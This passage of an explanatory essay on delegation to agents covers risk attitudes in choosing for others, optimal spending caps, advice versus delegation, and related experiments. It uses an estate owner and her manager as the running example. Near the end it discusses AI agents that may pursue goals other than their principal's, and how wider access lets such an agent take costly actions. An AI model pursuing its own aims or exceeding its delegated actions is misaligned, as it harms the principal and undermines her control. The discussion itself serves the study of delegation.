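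Caution can also be the wrong default for someone in difficulty. Hecht, another critic whom Thoma discusses, argues that an agent may gamble for a person if winning could lift her to a minimally decent life. If someone needed 15,000 by spring to avoid losing her home, selling her barley for 10,000 would guarantee that she lost it. Jonker, by contrast, argues that the vulnerability of the people affected is an especially strong reason for caution.

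### Choosing for several people

The principle becomes harder to apply when a decision affects a group. Pettigrew describes eight roped climbers whose leader has to choose, without consulting them, between descending safely and trying for the summit at the risk of serious injury to everyone. They all agree on how good or bad each outcome would be, but three would rather descend and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should choose to descend, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious members.

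But an agent can use the group's attitude to risk and still choose what nobody in the group wants. In an example from Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a safe option gives Asa and Bea 2 units of well-being each. A gamble gives one of them 5 units and the other none, and each is equally likely to get the 5. Both are cautious enough to prefer the safe option. Yet the gamble always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so an agent who maximises the total will choose it whatever attitude to risk he uses. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* raises a related objection to Buchak's theory of fair distribution, which also leads to choices that go against everyone's preferences.

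Pettigrew replies that the agent has to justify his attitude to risk to Asa and Bea, but not necessarily the choice itself, because he was pursuing their total while each of them was thinking of her own share. This is consistent, but it would be odd for a manager to tell this to two joint owners who had hired him. If the prize were money, the manager could suggest that they take the gamble and split the money, which would give each of them 2.5.

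### What people do when they take risks for others

If people were naturally more cautious with other people's interests, Buchak's default would need little enforcement. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Overall, people took 0.009 standard deviations more risk for others than for themselves, which is practically no difference, but the result varied between kinds of decision.

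| Kind of decision | Results combined | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 9 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Money | 54 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

If choices follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.55 means that the average person choosing for someone else took more risk than about 71% of people choosing for themselves. One possible explanation is that people follow social norms when they choose for others, and that these norms encourage risk-taking in love and caution in medicine.

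"Risk" can also be ambiguous in medicine. The older couples near Nottingham, for example, were bolder about treatment but more cautious about death when deciding for their partners than when deciding for themselves.

The result for money is the most relevant to the barley, but nearly all of those studies involved small sums. When the choice was worded purely in terms of losing money, people took less risk for others (−0.26).

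Professionals might behave differently because they regularly choose for others and may have to explain their choices. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway. Mayiwar published the hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. Financial advisers chose between a safe and a risky pension investment, for themselves or for a client. Leaders in local government and at a hospital faced similar choices about layoffs, and a broader sample of employees and leaders considered a salary negotiation.

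Mayiwar found no consistent difference between choosing for oneself and for someone else. In all four experiments, however, people took more risk when the same choice was described in terms of losses instead of gains.

The largest experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, and the others could detect differences of 0.36 to 0.39. The experiments would very probably have found differences as large as the 0.66 to 0.78 reported in earlier studies with similar high-stakes scenarios, but they could easily have missed a difference of 0.10, the average in another meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020). The choices were also hypothetical, so advisers did not have to answer to clients for real losses, such as a lost pension.

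Individual studies conflict on whether people are more cautious for others than for themselves, even in simple choices about money. *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that people choosing between possible gains were less cautious for a stranger than for themselves. *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more cautious for others when they had learned the odds from experience, but that the difference disappeared when they also saw a description of the odds.

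*Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* offers a possible reason for such conflicts. In its experiment, where outcomes affected real recipients, cautious people took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, while people who liked risk took less, so a group's average would depend on who was in it. People showed no such shift when choosing for friends. But when Batteux and colleagues combined the studies, whether the recipient was a stranger or someone close made no significant difference overall.

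According to Polman and Wu, what people choose for others is also largely unrelated to what they predict those others would choose. So a manager who correctly guesses that the owner would sell the barley may still store it. Medical proxies tend to project their own wishes onto patients, and the manager has reason to suspect that he likewise projects his own taste for risk onto the owner.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, conclude that people's track records and general descriptions of their own attitude to risk are more reliable evidence than their choices between lotteries. Because even this evidence is fairly coarse, they suggest that an AI agent may do better to match each user to one of a few preset risk classes than to learn an exact attitude. The manager could ask the owner whether she considers herself cautious with money, then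 check her accounts to see whether she usually sold her barley in September or held it until spring.

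## How much discretion should the principal give?

So far the manager has mostly wanted what the owner wants but has had difficulty finding out what that is. Now suppose he knows exactly what she wants but would like to spend a little more than she would, because he enjoys a handsome estate and she pays for it. She can decide in advance which choices to allow him. Economists call the permitted choices a delegation set.

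The economist Bengt Holmström began the formal study of this problem in the 1970s. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes his standard example, which fits a repair budget well. Spending on each repair ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 10,000. The manager inspects the damage and learns the right amount, but the owner knows only that every amount from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right. The manager would like to spend 0.1 more than the right amount, and this gap is his bias. The owner's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 and an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04. She can't use bonuses to change what he wants.

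### The best cap

If he may spend whatever he likes, he always overspends by 0.1 and her expected loss is 0.01. A minimum wouldn't help, since he never wants to spend too little. A maximum, c, can help. When the right amount is below c − 0.1, he still overspends by 0.1. When it is higher, he spends exactly c. Write θ for the right amount. Her expected loss is 0.01 × (c − 0.1) for the repairs below the cap, plus the integral of (c − θ)² from c − 0.1 to 1 for the rest. Together these come to

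0.01 × (c − 0.1) + [0.001 + (1 − c)³] / 3.

The slope of this expression is 0.01 − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 0.9. With that cap, her expected loss is 0.008 + 0.002/3, or about 0.0087.

The 0.9 cap also makes sense without calculus. When he hits it, the right amount is between 0.8 and 1, so her best guess is 0.9, the same as the cap. If she capped him at 0.8, he would hit the cap whenever the right amount was above 0.7. Her best guess would then be 0.85, so she should let him spend more.

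For any bias b up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b and the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. A manager who wants to overspend by 0.4 should have a cap of 0.6. At a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to 0.5, which is what the principal would spend on every repair if she knew nothing about it, so she gains nothing by delegating.

A cap is the best delegation set in this example, but not always. Suppose repairs come in only three sizes, for which the right amounts are 0, 0.5 and 1. The owner can permit those amounts and forbid everything in between. A manager who wants to spend 0.6 on a medium job will then choose 0.5, because it is much closer to 0.6 than 1 is, and the owner gets the right amount every time. Anesi and Seidmann find that gaps of this kind are typical when the number of possible situations is limited. They give the example of a jury that might compromise on a lesser charge when it can't agree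 about a serious one. A judge can prevent this by telling the jury to convict on the lesser charge only if the defendant committed that offence.

### Why asking for advice can be worse

The owner could instead ask the manager how much each repair needs and then set the amount herself. If she believed his figures, he would add 0.1 to each of them. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add more. She therefore can't rely on exact figures from him.

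Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased adviser in this position can still be believed if he is vague. In equilibrium, he reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, each range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, so at most two fit between 0 and 1. The manager says "small job" when the right amount is below 0.3 and "big job" when it is above. She spends 0.15 on a small job and 0.65 on a big one, the middle of each range. If the right amount is exactly 0.3, he would like to spend 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so he has no reason to lie about jobs on either side of the line. Her expected loss is

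(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031.

If she asks him nothing and spends 0.5 on every repair, her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Arrangement | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Manager decides, with a cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| Manager decides freely | 0.010 |
| Manager advises and owner decides | 0.031 |
| Owner decides alone | 0.083 |

The choice of cap matters much less here than whether the principal delegates at all. Full discretion reduces her loss by about two thirds compared with taking the agent's advice, and the cap reduces the remaining loss by about 13%.

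In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as their conflict isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. This holds even when the conflict is tiny. If the manager's bias falls from 0.1 to 0.01, her loss under full discretion falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001. His advice also improves, but even this small bias forces him to keep it quite vague. It distinguishes only seven sizes of job, so her loss when she relies on it falls only to 0.0033.

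The more uncertain the principal is, the more she gains from the manager's knowledge, and delegating helps her only if that gain is larger than the loss from his overspending. In the budget example, full discretion is better than deciding alone as long as he overspends by less than about 0.29. But if she already knew that a repair needed between 0.45 and 0.55, she could spend 0.5 and expect to lose only 0.0008, so giving full discretion to a manager who overspends by 0.1 would not help her.

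Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A veto was still valuable in the case of the lime trees because the manager meant well but didn't know what the principal wanted, so he learned about her preferences from her answer. A manager who knows what she wants but has other aims will presumably shape his proposals to get past her veto, and she learns less from them.

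Delegation's advantage over advice depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* considers a principal who has to say yes or no to a project she knows nothing about. Advice and delegation then lead to the same outcome, because she can't adjust the size of the project to correct for the agent's bias. Advice can do better than delegation when the agent knows only part of what matters, when the principal has information of her own, or when she can't tell in advance whether her interests will conflict with the agent's.

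### How people restrict agents in experiments

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested the last of these cases on 466 people in Amsterdam. A manager could let a worker choose among projects A, B and C. Only the worker knew which of four possible situations applied. In three of them, the manager and the worker preferred the same project. In the fourth, A paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, C paid the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B paid each of them 80.

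The manager should permit fewer projects when the conflict is more likely. The table shows the manager's expected payoff from each delegation set, assuming that workers choose whatever pays them most. It also shows the average number of projects that managers actually permitted when they had to delegate.

| Chance that interests agree | Permit A, B and C | Permit A and B | Permit only A | Average number permitted |
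|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 60.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 1.7 |

Managers tightened their restrictions when they should have, but not enough. When interests were likely to agree, managers withheld at least one project in 34% of cases, although permitting all three paid best. When conflict was likely, they permitted two or three projects in 58% of cases, although permitting one paid best. Some of the difference between the first and last rows may come from the researchers collecting those results in separate waves.

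Advice worked better than the simplest models predict. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's, and distorted it mainly when those interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of trusting managers may be enough to make honest messages worthwhile for everyone else. The figure of 0.031 for the estate owner may therefore be too pessimistic about real advisers. Managers who could choose between advice and delegation often kept the decision and asked for advice. In an earlier experiment, *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) likewise found that people delegated more when theory favoured it, though many still kept the decision.

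### Authority and effort

The repair example assumes that the manager already knows the right amount. In practice he has to inspect the roof, and he may not bother if the owner is likely to overrule him. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner who approves his proposals without checking them leaves him with real authority. If she starts investigating repairs herself, she can overrule him more often, and he has less reason to investigate. If she gives him formal authority, she loses some control, but he has more reason to find out what needs doing.

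In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned this into an experiment. A principal and an agent faced 35 hidden cards, of which one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and the rest paid nothing. Another card was visible and paid each of them 10. Each could pay for a chance to see all the cards, and the more they paid, the higher the chance. The person without authority could recommend a card to the person with authority, who chose one.

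In the version most favourable to delegation, the principal earned 40 from her best card and 35 from the agent's best card. If she kept authority, the model predicted that she would have a 45% chance of learning the cards and he would have a 35% chance. After paying 5.1 for her effort, she could expect

0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 0.35 × 35 + 0.55 × 0.65 × 10 − 5.1 ≈ 23.3.

If she delegated, his chance would rise to 55% and hers would fall to 25%. Her effort would cost only 1.6, and she could expect

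0.55 × 35 + 0.45 × 0.25 × 40 + 0.45 × 0.75 × 10 − 1.6 ≈ 25.6.

The principal can gain by letting the agent pick the card he likes best. But when his favourite paid her only 20, delegating would have reduced her expected payoff, because his extra effort would not have made up for what she lost from his choice.

Principals delegated only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected earnings. Their beliefs about how hard the agents would work were fairly accurate, and in a clear majority of cases those beliefs implied that they should delegate. Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who delegated, learned the cards and then saw the agent pick his own favourite was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who earned the same amount without learning the cards. Principals also delegated more in a version where they could never learn the cards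 after delegating, even though delegation was less profitable there.

The principals had some reason to expect self-interest, since agents who had authority and knew the cards chose their own favourite 97.3% of the time. But keeping authority also had a drawback, because between 30% and 50% of the people without authority, depending on the version, put in no effort. Most of the 504 participants were students playing for small sums, and real employers can reward effort in other ways. Even so, an owner who insists on approving every repair may find that her manager stops looking for better builders.

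### Gaining from an agent who differs from you

In the budget example, the principal always prefers a less biased agent if the agent already knows the facts. But *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) shows that when the agent has to work to find out the facts, the principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to one who shares her preferences exactly.

An unbiased manager who hasn't inspected a repair would spend 0.5, which is also the owner's best guess. She could give him a reason to inspect by forbidding amounts around 0.5, so that he has to make a clearly bad choice if he stays ignorant, but that choice would hurt her as much as him. A manager with a bias of 0.1 would spend 0.6 if he hadn't inspected. If she forbids everything between 0.5 and slightly more than 0.7, he will spend 0.5 instead. This penalty for not inspecting raises his expected loss by 0.01 and lowers hers by the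 same amount.

The gap also has a downside for her, because a manager who inspects and finds that 0.6 is right can't spend that amount. Ball and Gao find that when the bias is small enough, the best delegation set combines such a gap with a cap on high amounts. They also find that the principal prefers a small bias to none only under some assumptions about how the cost of finding out rises with effort.

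A principal can also benefit from an agent whose beliefs differ from hers. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) describe a president appointing a minister who will choose between two policies. The right policy is worth 1 to each of them, and the wrong one is worth 0. Suppose the president is 80% sure that the second policy is right, and that a minister can find out for certain through effort he would give up 0.3 to avoid. A minister who is also 80% sure thinks investigating would raise his chance of being right by only 0.2, so he doesn't investigate. One who is 50% sure expects a gain of 0.5, so he does. The president should appoint the less certain minister, since she then gets 1 instead of an expected 0.8.

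In the fuller model, a minister can choose which evidence to look for, and his initial opinion affects what he finds. The best appointment is then usually someone who leans the same way as the president but less strongly. Likewise, an owner who is nearly certain that her fields should stay as pasture might do better with a manager who has some doubts, if a manager without them would be tempted not to investigate.

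### When the owner doesn't know the bias

To set the best cap, the owner must know that the manager wants 0.1 too much, and owners seldom have such a figure. One way to detect an agent's own interests is to compare what he does for clients with what he does for himself. An estate agent who keeps 1.5% of the sale price gains only 150 if another two weeks of viewings raise the price by 10,000, so he has little reason to wait. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that estate agents left their own houses on the market longer than their clients' houses and got higher prices for them.

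The financial advisers in Canada, by contrast, bought the same expensive funds for themselves as for their clients. Estate agents apparently know that waiting can bring a higher price but advise clients to sell anyway. The comparison isn't perfect, since an estate agent's own house may differ from clients' houses in ways that sales records don't show. But a client who suspects her adviser can learn something by asking what he did with his own money.

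A principal who can't measure an agent's bias may still be able to neutralise it. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) considers a principal who delegates many decisions and knows how the circumstances vary, but not how biased the agent is. If the agent's preferred choices are always too high or too low by the same amount, she can protect herself against the worst case by fixing the total across all the decisions and letting him divide it among them.

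Suppose two repairs need 0.2 and 0.6, and the owner has fixed the total at 1. A manager with any constant bias b would like to spend 0.2 + b and 0.6 + b. Since he can't change the total, he does best by being equally far from his ideal on both, so he spends 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the value of b. The owner would divide the money the same way.

The total may be wrong, but this matters less when there are many independent repairs. If the manager sees all N repairs before dividing a total of N/2, the principal's expected loss per repair is 1/(12N). With ten repairs this is 0.0083, slightly less than with a separate cap of 0.9 on each, and with a hundred it is 0.0008. This result depends on the manager's bias being constant. A manager who likes to treat every building alike, or to overspend on his favourites, can still divide the total badly. Frankel makes the same point about a teacher who has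 to give a class a fixed average grade and could give everyone a B.

### When she doesn't know what will come up

An owner who has just bought an estate may have no idea whether small or large repairs are more common. In September 2026, two groups of economists independently studied delegation without such information, and then combined their results. Both judged each rule by its expected loss in the worst possible situation.

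If the owner has to set a fixed rule, *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends full discretion when the agent's bias is at most 0.5, and otherwise fixing the spending at 0.5 herself. With a bias of 0.1, full discretion has a worst-case loss of 0.01. A cap of 0.9 has the same worst case, because the agent overspends by 0.1 on smaller jobs and is never more than 0.1 away from the right amount on larger ones. She can therefore keep the cap without relying on her guess that all amounts are equally likely. A tighter cap is riskier. With a cap of 0.8, a repair that needs 1 gives her a loss of 0.04.

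She can improve the guarantee by leaving part of the rule to chance. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.5, so any fixed rule has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25. In an example from He and colleagues, the owner fixes the spending at 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the manager choose any amount from 0.5 to 1. If almost nothing needs doing, her expected loss is

1/3 × 0.25² + 2/3 × 0.5² = 0.1875.

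This is also her expected loss when the right amount is 0.5 or 1, and no other right amount gives a higher one. The fixed amount limits her loss when little needs doing, and the discretion limits it when a lot does.

The best random rule reduces the worst-case loss further, to about 0.167. The manager may always spend a default amount of about 0.41, but may never spend between 0.41 and 0.59. Above that gap, he is sometimes allowed to choose from a range with random limits. The gap keeps him at the default when little needs doing. In that case the manager would like to spend 0.5, but 0.41 is as close to it as 0.59, so he has no reason to ask for more. According to He and colleagues, this resembles how companies keep investment at a routine level until a project passes a hurdle, and then release a much larger sum.

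The owner of an estate could probably use the default and the hurdle, but the lottery is harder to carry out because she would have to refuse some good requests after a random draw and stick to those refusals. The lottery is hardly worth trying when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.1, the best random rule improves on the fixed worst-case loss of 0.01 by only about one part in 8,000. More usefully, the same rule remains best if she knows only the largest bias the manager might have.

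McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, allow the agent's bias to change with the circumstances. Where the two parties barely disagree, the principal can let the agent choose freely. Where they disagree more, she should restrict him, and beyond some point she should ignore his reports. If there are several decisions, the principal doesn't know how they are related, and the disagreement follows a similar pattern in each, she can do no better than to delegate them separately.

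Frankel's advice to fix a total differs from this because the two principals are unsure about different things. Frankel's principal knows how circumstances vary but not the agent's bias, while McGovern and colleagues' principal knows the bias but fears that every roof will leak at once. If ten repairs each need 1 and the owner has fixed the total at 5, the manager can spend only 0.5 on each, and she loses 0.25 per repair. With separate caps of 0.9, she would lose 0.01 per repair. She could reasonably fix a yearly total for routine repairs, whose number she can predict from old accounts, and set separate limits for storm damage.

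### Every decision or one kind of decision

The owner's instruction covers every kind of decision, while a cap on repairs limits only one. Herrmann and colleagues require near-perfect alignment before a principal hands over every possible decision.

Suppose that, even after learning everything about how the manager thinks, the owner would still rank two actions differently from him. She might face a choice between exactly those two actions, and she would do better to make that choice herself. To be willing to hand over every decision, she must therefore expect to agree with him about every pair of actions, which few people would expect even of their spouse.

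The condition is much weaker when she delegates only the decisions that are likely to arise. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob come across boxes that they may open or leave shut. Each box holds one of several equally likely payoffs, and they know the possible payoffs but not which one is inside. Alice can reach three kinds of box and Bob can reach five.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Who can reach it |
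|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Bob |

Alice and Bob both open every box except the third. If each box within reach is equally likely to turn up, Alice earns an average of (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67 by choosing for herself and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5) / 5 = 1.9 by letting Bob choose. She still gains by delegating if Bob charges her a fee of up to 1.23 per box.

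Alice can gain from delegating even if Bob's interests distort his choices. Suppose someone pays Bob 3 for each box he opens, so he opens the third as well. Alice's average falls to about 1.57, which is still more than 0.67. But giving Bob access to more boxes can make misalignment more dangerous. If he received 10 for each box he opened and could also open a sixth that always costs Alice 8, he would do so. Her average would fall to about −0.03, so she should choose for herself.

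Herrmann and colleagues point out that classic delegation models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic when the agent is an AI system. A principal deciding what to delegate to a software agent has to consider how often it judges correctly, what goals other than hers it might pursue, and what actions it can take that she can't. She can delegate some small, recurring decisions and compare the results, but trial and error is a poor way to find out whether to trust the agent with a large decision, such as selling a field.

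### When the agent doesn't know what she wants

In all these models, the agent knows what the principal wants. Anesi and Seidmann explicitly assume that each party knows exactly how the other values every outcome. The manager who overspends by 0.1 knows the right amount and chooses to exceed it. These models don't include a manager who drains the pond because he mistakenly thinks the principal would like more pasture.

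Adding this kind of ignorance can reverse the comparison between advice and delegation. Suppose the right amount also depends on how attached the owner is to the building. She would spend 0.2 more than usual on half of the buildings and 0.2 less on the other half, and the manager can't tell which are which. He would still like to spend 0.1 more than she would. If he decides freely, her expected loss rises by 0.2² to

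0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

If he only tells her whether a job is small or big, she can adjust the amount to suit her own attachment, and her loss stays at about 0.031. Advice is now better than full discretion. With these numbers, this is true whenever her attachments move the right amount by more than about 0.14 in either direction.

If the manager has no bias, the case for advice is even stronger. He can report exactly what he found, she can believe him, and together they get every repair right. If he decides alone, she loses 0.04 on average. The only reason to delegate is then to avoid the trouble of reading and answering his reports, and the models of biased advisers ignore that trouble. How much discretion she should give a well-meaning agent therefore depends mainly on how much he knows about her and how much of her time a decision is worth.

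She can also make delegation safer by telling him more about which buildings she loves, which he could not learn from a tighter cap. If she wrote "spend more on anything my parents built", and this reduced his uncertainty about her attachments from 0.2 to 0.05, her loss under full discretion would fall from 0.05 to 0.0125, less than half her loss from taking his advice.

A cap can even do harm when the agent doesn't know the owner's wishes or when something happens that she didn't foresee. Her limit of 5,000 per job is a sensible restriction on someone who likes spending, but it also kept the manager from bracing the cedar. She could have added an exception to the delegation set for emergencies involving things her father planted, but only if she had thought of the cedar beforehand.
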